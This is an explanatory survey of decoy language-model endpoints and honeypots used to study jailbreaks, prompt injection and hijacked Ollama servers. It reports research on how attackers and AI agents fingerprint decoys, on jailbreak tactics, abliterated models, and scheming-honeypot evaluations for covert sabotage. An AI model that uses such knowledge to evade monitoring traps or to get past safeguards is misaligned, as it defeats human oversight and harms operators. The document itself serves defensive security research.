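# Decoy Model Endpoints for Studying Jailbreaks: Methods, Findings and Limits

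## What a decoy model endpoint is and what it can observe

A language-model endpoint is a network address that takes text from a program and returns text that a model has written. Chat applications, coding tools and automated help desks send the user's words to an endpoint, along with any standing instructions from their operators, and show the user the reply. A decoy endpoint looks like any other but has no real customers. Researchers and security firms put decoys where strangers will find them and record every request, partly to learn how people try to make models do what their developers trained them to refuse.

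Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware, is a simple example of the kind of endpoint a decoy imitates. It listens on port 11434 by default, and the example request to /api/generate in its documentation contains little more than a model name and a prompt. Any program that can reach the port can send the same request. A decoy has to accept it and answer in the expected format.

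### Jailbreaks and three things close to them

A jailbreak is any input, however it is worded, meant to make a model produce output that its safety training or filters would otherwise prevent. Someone who wants a drug recipe might put the request inside a story, write it in a little-used language or an unusual character encoding, or spread it over several turns of conversation.

Prompt injection targets the operator's instructions. For example, a shop might tell its help-desk model to discuss only deliveries. A customer whose message makes the model recite those instructions has carried out a prompt injection, even though the instructions contain nothing forbidden. The injected text can also arrive indirectly, in a web page or document that the model reads for someone.

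One message can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, and published taxonomies do not separate the two cleanly. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a Technical University of Denmark study of decoy Ollama servers, uses a survey by Tamuka and colleagues that lists overriding a model's refusals under injection but puts jailbreaking in a separate class of attempts to elicit prohibited output. Anyone comparing the "jailbreak" counts of two studies therefore has to check which prompts each study included. This matters a good deal because the Danish decoys received far more prompts asking a model about itself and its host than prompts asking for anything harmful.

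LLMjacking is the use of someone else's model access without permission, through a stolen key or an open server. It is theft of a service, and the thief's requests may all be ones the model would accept. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reported that attackers had built an AI agent that took over exposed models and used them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

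Finally, an abliterated model makes jailbreaking unnecessary. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and anyone can download and change them. Abliteration changes the weights so that the model stops refusing requests but keeps most of its abilities. A visitor who tells a decoy server to download such a model shows that they prefer a model without refusals. The request contains no jailbreak tactic, so researchers studying tactics can learn little else from it.

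### The honeypot idea

Network security has used decoys, called honeypots, for decades. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), a framework for building decoy AI services, defines a honeypot as something reachable over a network that does no productive work and that its owner places where attackers will find it, so that anything done with it counts as evidence. Because a decoy has no customers, an analyst doesn't have to separate attacks from customer traffic, as on a working server, and can learn something from every contact about whoever made it.

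Not every contact is hostile. Search engines such as Shodan and Censys continually catalogue whatever responds on the public internet, including decoys. Elzer and colleagues therefore do not treat all traffic to their servers as malicious, even though they never advertised the servers. Much of the traffic consists of reconnaissance probes, which check whether a service is running or which model it uses, and a probe from a research scanner can look much like one from a thief.

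Decoys differ in how much of a real service they reproduce, which the field calls the interaction level. A low-interaction decoy returns replies in the right format, plausible error messages and a fixed list of models. A medium-interaction decoy has some working functions, so a model that a visitor has "downloaded" later appears in the list. A high-interaction decoy is a complete working system, which for a language-model endpoint means running a real model. A jailbreak can succeed or fail only against a real model, but many designers prefer canned replies. Hammouchi and Lenzini, for example, used them because they did not want to give attackers a live model to manipulate.

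A decoy can be a piece of data rather than a server. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, a practical guide, describes a honeytoken as data that exists only to raise an alert when somebody accesses it, such as an account or a file that nobody has any reason to use. The most important kind for model research is the bait credential, a key or password planted to be stolen. Programs identify themselves to commercial model services with a key, a long string that works like a password. Anyone who uses a planted key has taken it from where the researcher left it.

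The word honeypot has two other uses in writing about AI. In safety testing, it means a situation that tempts a model to misbehave. *AutoHoney* places opportunities for covert sabotage in real codebases, and *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar framework tried on Google's Gemini models. Honeypot can also mean a trap for AI agents that attack ordinary servers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) reports on a fake login server with hidden instructions to language models, which found 8 possible AI agents among 8,130,731 attack attempts.

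### What an exposed server offers

Most open decoys imitate servers that somebody has exposed by mistake or for convenience, and Ollama is a common choice. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, notes that changing one setting opens it to the internet. Users then need no password, because the local interface "does not require authentication", according to Ollama's documentation.

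Hammouchi and Lenzini blame exposure less on careless owners than on software that is designed for a trusted network and leaves isolation to whoever installs it. Ollama's documented set-up for several users accepts connections from everywhere. Other causes are less obvious. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the standard example for running Ollama inside Docker, a tool for packaging software, publishes the port to other machines, and that Docker routes the traffic past a common Linux firewall that the owner may be relying on.

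A stranger who finds such a server has the powers of an administrator as well as those of a user.

| Function | Paths | What a caller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Version | /api/version | Read which release of Ollama is running |
| Model information | /api/tags, /api/ps, /api/show | List the installed models, see which are in memory, read a model's details and prompt template |
| Model management | /api/pull, /api/push, /api/create, /api/copy, /api/delete | Download, upload, build, duplicate or remove models |
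| Text generation | /api/generate, /api/chat | Send a prompt or a whole conversation and receive a reply |
| Embeddings | /api/embed | Turn text into lists of numbers for search |

An Ollama server's model list can include larger models that run in Ollama's own cloud, to which the server passes requests. In a scan that Cornelißen describes, 79 percent of the open servers listed at least one cloud model. If the owner has signed in, a stranger could use the owner's account through the open port without exploiting any flaw. The number of owners who had signed in is unknown.

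The most recent count comes from that same scan, in which the security firm Rapid7 looked for open model servers on 10 November 2026. Rapid7 found 7,675 running Ollama. The most were in Germany (1,306), followed by China (1,130) and the United States (1,097).

Much larger counts have been published, but most of them measure something else. SentinelLABS reports 175,108 Ollama hosts, but that is every host its partner saw over 293 days. More than a third appeared in only one observation, and a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Elzer and colleagues cite a similar cumulative total of 152,137 endpoints over 362 days, along with a Shodan count of nearly 20,000. The Shodan count is still more than twice Rapid7's, probably in part because the scanners differ in what they accept as an open Ollama server. Counts that include other software are higher still. *The internet’s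 attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives Censys's total for exposed AI-related software as 267,915 addresses in July 2026, up 63 percent in nine months. That total covers 44 products, and one of them, the workflow tool n8n, accounts for 113,926 of the addresses.

Decoys inflate these counts too. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found Ollama on about 21,100 hosts in a one-day snapshot. Over half were in a single Amazon network, and more than 70 percent of the Amazon hosts ran 49 or more different services at once, which no ordinary owner of a model server does. No host at the hosting company Hetzner ran more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were honeypots and dropped every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. It then sent two harmless questions to each remaining host, and about 1,500 answered at least one. So roughly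 one in fourteen hosts in the raw count both passed the honeypot filter and answered a stranger's question.

Strangers do access exposed model servers. Rapid7 found signs of this in the model lists of 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it examined. Some entries had names that looked like markers left by a scanner, and others were models fetched from bare IP addresses. On 1,190 servers, the list included three entries named after GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, presumably small models that had been renamed. Model lists show what visitors installed but not what they typed, so studying their prompts requires a server that records them.

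### Three placements and their visitors

The commonest placement is an apparently misconfigured open server. Visitors find it by scanning, or by looking it up in an index that somebody else's scan has filled, and they do so fast: Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, describes 14 such decoys whose first malicious request came within five hours. Hammouchi and Lenzini divide the expected visitors to AI services into five classes, which they order from the most common and least sophisticated upwards:

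- scanners that send a few fixed probes to every address and rarely return
- fingerprinters that catalogue models and versions
- credential abusers, who present stolen or guessed keys
- exploit operators with payloads for particular software flaws
- agentic actors, which carry on long sessions and call tools

Most visitors to an open port are scanners, fingerprinters and exploit operators. Few request generated text, and in Lenhard's network only about 6 percent of addresses did.

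None of the five classes consists of people attempting jailbreaks, which seems right for open servers. Anyone who controls the model list can install an abliterated model instead of trying to jailbreak one that refuses. They may not even need to, because SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts running standard "uncensored" prompt templates that remove the model's safety limits. An open decoy is good for studying server takeovers but less suited to studying jailbreaks, because it gives visitors easier ways to get the same output.

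A leaked-key decoy is a bait credential that opens a real account at a commercial model service, where the researcher watches what the account does. A port scan will not find it. Visitors either hunt for keys in published code and careless configuration files or get access from someone who does, perhaps by paying, since a market resells cut-price access obtained partly with stolen keys. Hammouchi and Lenzini build a variant in which the key leads to an imitation of the commercial service with no model behind it. They describe this as shifting observation from who connects to who holds a key and what they do with it. Callers cannot swap the weights of a commercial model, so anyone who wants forbidden output from a real account has to get past the safeguards. Consistent with this, Hammouchi and Lenzini list attempts to bypass safety as an expected capture only for their imitation of Google's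 Gemini interface, which callers reach with a key.

In diversion, the operator of a service with real customers screens incoming requests and sends suspicious-looking ones to a decoy model without telling the sender. The decoy therefore receives requests from people who came to use the real product, including those who try to defeat its safeguards by hand and would never go looking for a stray server. It also receives harmless requests from ordinary customers when the screen misjudges them. A tactic too new for the screen to catch goes to the production model, so the decoy never records it.

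### What decoy data add to laboratory attacks

Researchers already have many jailbreaks. In a laboratory, they choose a model, a list of forbidden requests and a method of attack, run the combination many times, and report how often it worked. Prize competitions add human ingenuity, but the organisers still pick the targets and pay for success. Both approaches show what can work against a given model, but not how common a tactic is outside these settings, what its users are after, or whether they give up at the first refusal, because the participants are carrying out a task set for them.

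Reworr and Volkov likewise complain that controlled tests had shown that AI hacking agents could attack systems, but not whether anyone was using them. A decoy records what people do without being asked to by researchers. Companies that sell model access hold similar records about their own users, but outsiders cannot normally inspect them, and no such company monitors self-hosted models. Elzer and colleagues found so little published data on what people send to private, internet-facing models that they had to base their decoy's replies on their own first observations.

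Researchers can't tell from a decoy log alone whether a prompt would jailbreak a real model, which laboratory tests can measure. A prompt that appears a thousand times may be popular because it works, or one script may keep resending it to a server that always gives the same answer. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to run the prompt against a real model, either when it arrives or later in a separate test.

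## Choosing between canned replies and a live model

A decoy endpoint's replies affect how far a visitor will go. A researcher can write the replies in advance or put a live model behind the endpoint. Two projects from autumn 2026 used prewritten replies: InferD, from the University of Luxembourg, and Ollure, the decoy in the Danish study. Both teams mainly wanted to record attacks on servers, but a researcher studying jailbreaks has more reason to use a model.

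### Two decoys without a model

Hammouchi and Lenzini call InferD's principle "deception without inference", where inference means running a model to produce text. For each kind of request, InferD draws a reply from a static response pool, a set of prewritten replies. A pool of text completions holds 40 to 60 replies, and a pool of model lists holds 15 to 20. InferD records the name of a model to download, the arguments of a tool call or the code in an exploit, but never performs the requested computation.

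This lets one program imitate many products. InferD, for example, presents 14 services from a single server. Nine are services that owners usually host themselves, such as Ollama and the notebook program Jupyter, and five are cloud interfaces, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Some appear to have a known security flaw, so that attackers send the payload they have prepared for it. InferD also scans every request for embedded code, shell characters and unexpected addresses, which can catch payloads that match no known flaw.

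When a decoy runs in a container (an isolated package for software) with standard port mapping, its log lists the container's own gateway as the source of every visit instead of the visitor's real address. No error appears, and the log looks complete. InferD avoids this problem by using the host machine's network directly.

Elzer and colleagues built two versions of Ollure, both of which imitate only Ollama. The low-interaction version gives one static reply to prompts, and it accepts commands to add or delete models but changes nothing. The medium-interaction version groups requests into sessions by IP address and User-Agent (the label a client program sends to identify itself), and ends a session after 30 minutes without a request. Each session has its own model list and running model.

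The medium-interaction version also answers some prompts correctly. It has a dictionary of common prompts with matching replies and two patterns that cover variations. It calculates basic sums. When a prompt asks it to repeat a word or phrase, it extracts the words and returns them.

Without artificial delays, Ollure would answer faster than Ollama. To find realistic delay ranges, the team timed ten calls to each endpoint, using three short questions for the endpoints that generate text.

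| Request | Delay |
|---|---|
| Prompt: initialisation | 281–357 milliseconds |
| Prompt: evaluation | 2.1–2.9 seconds |
| Prompt to a model not in memory | a further 52–54 seconds |
| Download or creation, existing or cloud model | 0.5–2 seconds |
| Download or creation, new model | from 22 seconds, rising with size; 512 seconds for 8 billion parameters |
| Other requests | 91–152 milliseconds |

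These delay ranges suit short answers. A real model takes longer to write a page than a word, so a decoy that returns long replies needs delays that grow with length.

Session tracking and better answers only modestly increased the share of visitors that sent more than one request, from 62.6 percent for the low-interaction decoy to 68.6 percent for the medium-interaction one. Many visitors are scripts that would probably have sent the same requests either way.

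Canned replies need very little hardware. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an April 2026 experiment in which an investigator disguised a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, as a high-performance AI server.

### Keeping attacks inside the decoy

Some visitors try to make a decoy connect to other machines. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports a campaign that used Ollama's download function to try to make servers contact addresses the attackers controlled. If a decoy carries out such requests, attackers can use it against third parties.

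Conventional decoys have had flaws that could let attackers use them against other systems. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes one in versions of Cowrie, a popular imitation of a login server, before 2.9.0. Cowrie's imitation download commands sent real web requests with no rate limit, so an attacker could use it to flood someone else's server. *Rouxii* also reports that Cowrie's filter for forbidden destinations missed a local address written in a mixed notation, and that only an unrelated fault stopped the connection.

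InferD therefore blocks outbound traffic with a rule in the Linux kernel rather than in its own code, so the block still works when one of its imitation services has a bug. All these services run under one unprivileged user account, and the rule drops every new outbound connection from that account. Replies to visitors still go out because they travel over connections that the visitors opened. The rule is necessary because container software allows outbound traffic by default and bypasses higher-level firewall settings.

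The rule's only exception is for connections to the machine itself, which InferD's internal proxy needs. A faulty service could therefore still reach other programs on that machine, so it is safest to run nothing else there.

A live model on the same machine can sit behind the same rule, but using a commercial provider's model means allowing connections to that provider. Either way, the model's text reaches the visitor, and that text alone can be enough to do harm. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes someone who connected an AI hacking agent to one of the firm's decoy Ollama servers and directed it at a French auction site. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt, but a firewall on the decoy could not have protected the site, because such an agent runs its tools elsewhere and needs only text from the model.

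### What a live model adds

After a refusal, a user may try another approach, and a partial answer shows them which one to pursue. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) argues that attackers who work over several turns adjust to the model's feedback, so a single refusal does not reveal what they want. It proposes questioning suspicious users to draw out their intentions. *AgentTrap* (2026) similarly argues that conventional decoys for AI hacking agents cannot keep an agent engaged once its strategy starts to change.

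A fixed pool of canned replies can include both refusals and answers that look compliant, but the decoy cannot select the one that fits the prompt. It records the visitor's first prompt, but any second message is a reaction to an arbitrary reply. Researchers could later test the logged prompt on a real model to see whether it works, but they would not learn what the visitor would have tried next.

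Sustained use can reveal how an attacker revises instructions. Clark (2026) reports in *LLMjacking evolved* that an intruder ran an automated hacking tool for about eight and a half hours on an open Ollama server that the security firm Sysdig could observe. The intruder kept rewriting the tool's instructions. The part that examined websites went through three versions, and the tool used each one for dozens of calls before the next replaced it. This was not jailbreaking, but jailbreak researchers want to see the same kind of revision.

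Even so, a first request can contain a lot. The endpoints that Zenity studied keep no memory between calls, so a client program resends its standing instructions and the whole conversation every time. One caller's requests to Zenity's decoys included a persona that claimed full legal authorisation and forbade ethical disclaimers. Some attackers also attempt the whole jailbreak in one message, and *HoneyTrap* (2026) tests its defence against such attacks. A static decoy can therefore collect jailbreaks already developed elsewhere, but it rarely shows how people develop them.

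Besides the risk that attackers will manipulate a live model, Hammouchi and Lenzini object that it costs money to run, its response times vary in ways a visitor can measure, and its replies are hard to reproduce for analysis. They accept that a model may be appropriate for studying attacks on models themselves, so they do not rule one out for a jailbreak study.

*SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on honeypots and language models, concludes that generated replies are probably too expensive for the mass of crude automated traffic and are not convincing enough for skilled humans. It recommends designing for AI agents instead. A paid account needs a strict spending limit, since Sysdig's worst-case estimate for stolen access was $46,000 a day.

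A researcher can make experiments with a live model more reproducible by saving every reply, keeping the same version of the model, and turning off random sampling so that the same input produces nearly the same output.

Abuse of a live model is harder to prevent, because a successful jailbreak gives the visitor what they asked for. Using a deliberately weakened model, such as a small one with little specialist knowledge, limits the harmful information a visitor can get. But its refusals may be easier to overcome, so a prompt that works on it may not work on a stronger model. The security firm Permiso accepted the risk of abuse when it put a live model behind a leaked key. Elzer and colleagues suggest a lightweight model as a possible next step for Ollure.

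A mixed design uses canned replies for routine requests and a model for the rest. Cobalt's *Building Honey-AI, Part 1* describes a broad imitation of AI services. An optional model writes replies for a fake command shell to keep sessions believable for longer.

| Design | What it captures | Cost | Main risk | How visitors unmask it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static pool (InferD) | Probes, exploit payloads, opening prompts | Very low | Small if outbound traffic is blocked | Checkable questions, repeated text, instant replies |
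| Session tracking and patterns (Ollure) | The same, plus what visitors do with models they "install" | Low, plus work on new patterns | Small if outbound traffic is blocked | Questions that no pattern covers |
| Live model | Whole conversations, including reactions to refusals | Rises with use | Visitors receive real and possibly harmful output | Answers that do not fit the advertised model |
| Mixed | Conversations that reach the model | Depends on how many requests reach the model | As for a live model | Changes of style or speed between replies |

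### How visitors recognise a decoy

The simplest way to test whether a decoy can reason is to ask a question with a known answer. Hammouchi and Lenzini expect only a small, sophisticated minority to test InferD's reasoning. But such questions are common among visitors who send prompts at all, and sums made up more than half of the prompts that Ollure received. The senders may not have checked the answers, but a script can do so easily.

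Ollure's two patterns handle sums but not the 1,536 requests visitors sent to reverse the characters in a token, nearly all of which used different tokens. Small models also make mistakes when reversing text, so a wrong answer does not always expose a decoy. An irrelevant answer is more suspicious, as is a wrong answer to a simple sum from a server that advertises a model with 70 billion parameters.

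Repetition is the next problem, and it appears sooner than one might expect. Suppose that a pool holds 50 replies and that each is equally likely. The second reply differs from the first with probability 49/50, the third differs from both with probability 48/50, and so on. The probability that nine replies are all different is

(49/50) × (48/50) × … × (42/50) ≈ 0.47

If a decoy picks each reply at random from a pool of 50, a visitor has a 53 percent chance of seeing a repeat within nine requests. Nine replies form 36 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 50 chance of matching. With 40 replies in the pool, the chance reaches 53 percent by the eighth request, and with 60 it reaches 55 percent by the tenth.

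A source will likely see a repeated reply well before it has sent more requests than the pool holds, which is when Hammouchi and Lenzini write that repeats begin. By that point, a repeat is certain. Seeing all 50 replies would take about 225 requests on average, but a source can estimate the size of the pool with far fewer. Thirty replies form 435 pairs, so about nine matching pairs would suggest a pool of roughly 50.

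Someone who sends three prompts has a 6 percent chance of seeing a repeat. A person trying one version of a jailbreak after another is much more likely to notice one. A real model often gives the same short answer to the same short question, so not every repeat is suspicious. Getting the same paragraph in reply to two unrelated prompts is much stronger evidence of canned replies.

To make repeats less obvious, InferD varies the token counts, timing headers, request identifiers and a few words of the content each time it uses a reply. If only one word varied, with ten alternatives, the pool of 50 replies would produce 500 distinct texts, and a visitor would need about 27 requests, instead of nine, for an even chance of an exact repeat. A visitor who ignored the changing word would still find only 50 different replies, so randomised fields hide repeats from simple comparison but not from careful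 analysis.

Variety in the replies can itself reveal a decoy, because a real server's model list stays the same until somebody changes it. If InferD draws a new list for every request, as its general description implies, two successive requests would return different lists at least 93 percent of the time. Ollure's medium-interaction version avoids this by keeping one list for each visitor.

InferD also answers in milliseconds, whereas a real model takes seconds. Hammouchi and Lenzini propose adding realistic delays between tokens, the pieces of text a model produces one at a time.

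Details of the connection can also give a decoy away. An imitation of a commercial service may have the wrong organisation in its security certificate or send its headers in an unusual order. InferD logs these details so that researchers can look for mismatches themselves. Bridges and colleagues list too many unrelated services on one machine as another common giveaway. InferD has 14 services, too few to be caught by the filter Censys used, which looked for more than 45, but few owners would run all nine of its self-hosted services together.

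Open-source decoys are also easier to identify if operators keep the default settings. Bridges and colleagues cite a study that found more than 19,000 honeypots using just 20 signatures of default responses. InferD and Ollure both have public code, so anyone who deploys them should at least rewrite the replies and model lists.

The most decisive test of a decoy is whether a request has any effect. An attacker can ask a server to download a file from an address they control and then watch for the connection. InferD's kernel rule blocks outbound traffic, so the connection never arrives. Any decoy that blocks this traffic will always fail the test, and Hammouchi and Lenzini accept that for the sake of safety.

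### Measuring realism

Researchers often test a decoy by comparing its replies with a fixed set of correct ones, by having people try it, or by putting it online and waiting for attackers. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) offers a more repeatable test that uses AI hacking agents as the attackers. Its decoys imitate 16 web applications, each with a defined goal for the attacker, such as changing an administrator's password. The agents are told that they may be facing a honeypot, and they can report one and stop attacking.

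The team measures how many requests each decoy receives, how much it costs to run and how often an agent identifies it as a decoy. Two control tests make these figures easier to interpret. In one, the same agents attack real versions of the applications, which shows how well they can hack and how often they mistake a real service for a decoy. In the other, the decoy has to pass the ordinary functional tests for the application it imitates.

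Model-backed decoys received 78.5 requests per session on average, compared with 30.7 for simple rule-based ones. The agents identified the model-backed decoys 24 percent of the time on average and the rule-based ones far more often. One agent, Gemini CLI, was unreliable at this because it also flagged many of the real applications.

A decoy can hold attackers longer and still be detected more often. When Vero and colleagues told the model to convince attackers that the application was secure, the average session grew to 101.9 requests, but detection rose to 45 percent. When they told it to slip instructions to any AI attacker, sessions shortened to 49.1 requests and detection reached 50 percent. The model also included these instructions in its replies to the harmless functional tests. A researcher who gives a decoy a second purpose should therefore test it again.

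*Honeyval* also tested two ways of mixing canned and generated replies, using Gemini 3 Flash as the decoy's model and Gemini CLI as the attacker. Reusing old replies when a request matched an earlier one raised detection from 38 to 59 percent. Letting a second model decide which requests could receive a fixed template raised detection only to 41 percent, but increased the average response time from 2.5 to 4.4 seconds. A mixed decoy can therefore work if it checks that a canned reply fits the request.

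The attacking agents cost 3.5 times as much to run as the decoys on average, so cost was less of a problem than one might expect. The decoys would lose this advantage against simple scripts, which cost almost nothing to run.

These results come from imitation web applications, and some may not carry over to model endpoints. The agents often cited slow replies as evidence of a honeypot. The decoys' median response times ranged from 3.3 to 13.7 seconds, which is strange for a web application but normal for a language model. Jailbreak researchers could adapt the method by giving the agents forbidden requests as goals and using a real Ollama server as the control.

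### AI agents that know what to look for

The agents in *Honeyval* knew only that honeypots might be present. Cordeiro and colleagues tested what happens when an agent also knows the signs of a honeypot. They built an AI penetration tester, a program that looks for weaknesses by attacking a system, and ran it with three open-weight models. Its targets were set up in eleven arrangements and included Cowrie and two imitations of industrial equipment.

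The agent had the same models, tools and targets in both conditions, but one prompt pointed out known signs of these honeypots and explained how to interpret them. The agent correctly identified 979 of 1,008 decoy services (97 percent) with those clues, compared with 19 percent without them. It wrongly called the one real service a honeypot only 0.7 percent of the time.

The evidence was available at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but without the clues the models seldom took it as a sign of deception. They recognised Cowrie, which imitates a more familiar kind of service, in 98 of 144 cases (68 percent) without clues, but the industrial decoys' services in only 11 percent. Cordeiro and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen more training data about common services. If so, an AI agent may be fairly good at noticing an odd language-model reply, though the study included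 no model endpoints.

The 97 percent figure applies to well-known decoys with published weaknesses, so it does not predict how often an agent would recognise a new or carefully altered one. Some of the signs would still apply to a canned endpoint. In runs without clues, models became suspicious of a service that accepted any password and of one that sent the same response to every request.

An agent that suspects it has reached a decoy can leave. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) studies agents that use signs of deception to decide whether to spend more of their limited budget on a machine. A fixed script may send every request on its list, but such an agent may stop after a few. The decoy's log would then contain the least about the visitors best able to recognise it.

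## Diverting suspected attackers from a live service to a decoy model

A company can study jailbreakers among its users by placing a gateway in front of its production model (the one that serves customers). The gateway is a program that scores each incoming request for signs of an attack and sends suspicious ones to a decoy model. The decoy keeps the exchange going with replies that give no real help, and the company uses the recorded exchanges to retrain the gateway's scoring.

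*HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) describes a system that covers all four steps. Two earlier designs, the bait-model guardrail in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* and the cooperating agents in *HoneyTrap*, deal mainly with the replies. All three used prepared attacks, so none shows what an unsuspecting attacker does after reaching the decoy.

### Scoring requests and conversations

HoneyRoute's gateway first converts a request into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the text. The embedding model has 0.8 billion parameters and is frozen, which means that Jin never retrains it. Seven small classifiers then read the embedding, each looking for a different type of attack, such as jailbreaks or malicious code. Each classifier gives a score s between 0 and 1, and the gateway divides the score by that classifier's own threshold τ. The largest of the seven ratios is the request's margin.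 The gateway diverts the request if

margin = max(s₁/τ₁, …, s₇/τ₇) ≥ 1

Each classifier has only about 70,000 parameters, so Jin can cover a new type of attack or correct a mistake with a few minutes of training. The gateway adds a median of 38 milliseconds to a request. A full guard model, which reads the request and writes a verdict, made no mistakes in Jin's first test but took 14.8 seconds per request.

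That test had 103 requests, of which 61 were attacks. HoneyRoute caught 56 of the attacks (a recall of 91.8 percent) and wrongly flagged 6 of the 42 harmless requests, so 90.3 percent of the requests it flagged were attacks (its precision). Jin also reports a false-positive rate of zero at 95 percent recall, but that cannot describe the same pooled scores, because loosening a threshold to catch more attacks never removes false alarms that occurred at the stricter setting.

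An attacker can also spread a jailbreak over several turns, none of which looks bad enough to divert, so HoneyRoute tracks how the margin changes over the conversation. Jin had a language model write 14 such attacks and 30 harmless conversations. Judging each turn separately caught every attack but also flagged 73 percent of the harmless conversations, and adding up suspicion across turns flagged 97 percent of the harmless ones. The trend in the margin was much more informative. In the attacks, the average margin rose from 0.94 at the first turn to 1.51 at the fifth, while in the harmless conversations it stayed flat, just below 1.

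Jin then combined the trend with a stricter limit on single turns and tested the rule on new scripts. The rule caught all 35 attacks and flagged 2 of 25 harmless conversations. The generated attacks may be harder to spot than real ones, since four attack sequences written by people exceeded the limit on their first turn.

A trend takes several turns to appear, and by then the production model has answered the earlier ones. When Jin restricted the rule to the turns seen so far, it fired at the final, openly harmful request in 8 of the 14 original attacks. The decoy then has to take over mid-conversation without an obvious change of style. Researchers also need to save the turns before the diversion, because they show how the attacker prepared the request.

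### Two decoys and their fidelity

HoneyRoute has two kinds of decoy. One is ordinary code with no model behind it. It sends prewritten replies, copies the production service's error messages and plants bait credentials. The other is a replica, a separate model from the same family as the production model, and the gateway records everything that passes through it.

Jin compares the decoys on two measures. Fidelity is the share of harmless requests for which the decoy's answer means the same as the production model's, as judged by another language model. Traceability is roughly the share of attack interactions leaving a signal that could help link an attacker's sessions. The two conflict because bait makes attackers easier to trace but makes replies less like normal ones.

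| Variant | Fidelity | Traceability |
|---|---|---|
| Replica without bait | 0.93 (264 of 284) | 1.0 |
| Bait only in replies to suspicious requests, worded naturally | 0.89 (224 of 252) | 0.83–1.0 |
| Bait in every reply | 0.08 (19 of 249) | 1.0 |

The replica's traceability is perfect by definition, because Jin counts the session log itself as a signal. The 0.08 figure is much less reliable. It rose to 0.80 when Jin swapped the order in which the judge saw the two answers, while the 0.89 figure fell only to 0.85. The 0.08 figure also doesn't measure prewritten replies. It comes from a variant in which Jin attached a fake credential to the replica's own answers, and Jin did not test the prewritten replies separately.

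The 0.89 may be too high. The selective variant was supposed to give fake credentials only to attackers, but it also put them in 116 of its 300 replies to harmless requests. The judge rejected 28 of the 300 replies and could not assess 48, so it must have accepted at least 40 that contained a fake credential. A real user would probably notice an unrelated password in a reply to a harmless request.

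A bigger gap is that Jin measured fidelity only on harmless requests. Attackers will also compare answers to attacks, and a decoy that matched the production model perfectly on those would be unsafe, because any jailbreak that worked on the production model would work on it too. None of HoneyRoute's experiments measures how harmful the decoy's answers are. A decoy that refuses or evades more often is safer but easier to recognise. Recognition matters most for new techniques, since Bridges and colleagues note that attackers have a reason to check for decoys, and to try easy known attacks, before they risk one that took more effort to develop.

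Traceability is also different from identification. Jin altered requests from 30 attack campaigns to imitate an attacker changing identity, then tested whether the system could match each to its original campaign. The system's first match was correct 56.7 percent of the time, far above chance, but accuracy fell to 25 percent when the database grew to 150 campaigns.

### Replies that draw attackers out

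*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, October 2025) keeps the protected model in the conversation and adds to its replies. The system sorts a message into one of thirteen sensitive topics, such as malware or violent crime, and judges which stage of a harmful project it might belong to, such as creation or dissemination. A bait model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, then writes a follow-up question meant to sound like progress to an attacker but contain no usable instructions. A filter rewrites the main answer if it includes steps, quantities or other details that somebody could act on.

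The idea is that a harmless user will take the question as an ordinary request for clarification, while an attacker who answers it will reveal more about their aim.

Wu and colleagues tested the guardrail on MHJ, a set of multi-turn jailbreaks. They used ActorAttack, which automatically revises its prompts in response to the model's answers. The guardrail defended successfully in 98.05 percent of cases, compared with 19.96 percent for GPT-4o's own safeguards. However, MHJ contains no harmless conversations, so a system that blocked every user would have scored 100 percent. The test therefore doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, which an operator would need to know before using the guardrail with customers.

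It is also unclear whether the bait worked. The paper describes its attractiveness score as measuring how well the bait lures users, but the scoring rule gives 0 to a user who follows the bait and 1 to a user who ignores it. The reported score of 0.08 means that the simulated attackers nearly always took the bait if the scoring rule is right, or hardly ever did if the description is right. Wu and colleagues call the paper "a very simple preprint" and promise larger experiments.

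In *HoneyTrap* (January 2026), Li, Lin and colleagues divide the deception among four agents, each with its own role prompt:

- The Threat Interceptor delays the reply and keeps it vague.
- The Misdirection Controller writes long, technical-sounding answers that suggest the jailbreak is about to succeed.
- The Forensic Tracker records each turn and labels the attacker's tactic and the stage of the attack.
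- The System Harmonizer reads the other agents' output and adjusts the strength of the deception.

The team wrote 100 attack conversations that use seven tactics, such as role play and gradual changes of topic, and assembled 100 harmless ones. Each conversation has 3 to 10 turns. They ran *HoneyTrap* and four other defences on four models, all of which are now old.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, best other defence | Attacks that succeeded, *HoneyTrap* | Conversations counted as misled, *HoneyTrap* |
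|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.4% | 6.4% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 11.8% | 5.7% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 14.0% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.4% | 9.4% | 67% |

Judge models rated every reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful). An attack succeeded if any reply scored at least 4. A conversation counted as misled if any reply scored exactly 2, so a single vague answer was enough. The same conversation could count as both misled and successfully attacked. The measure of misled conversations is based only on the text of the replies, so it cannot show whether attackers believed them or stayed longer because of them, which is what researchers studying jailbreaks would want to know.

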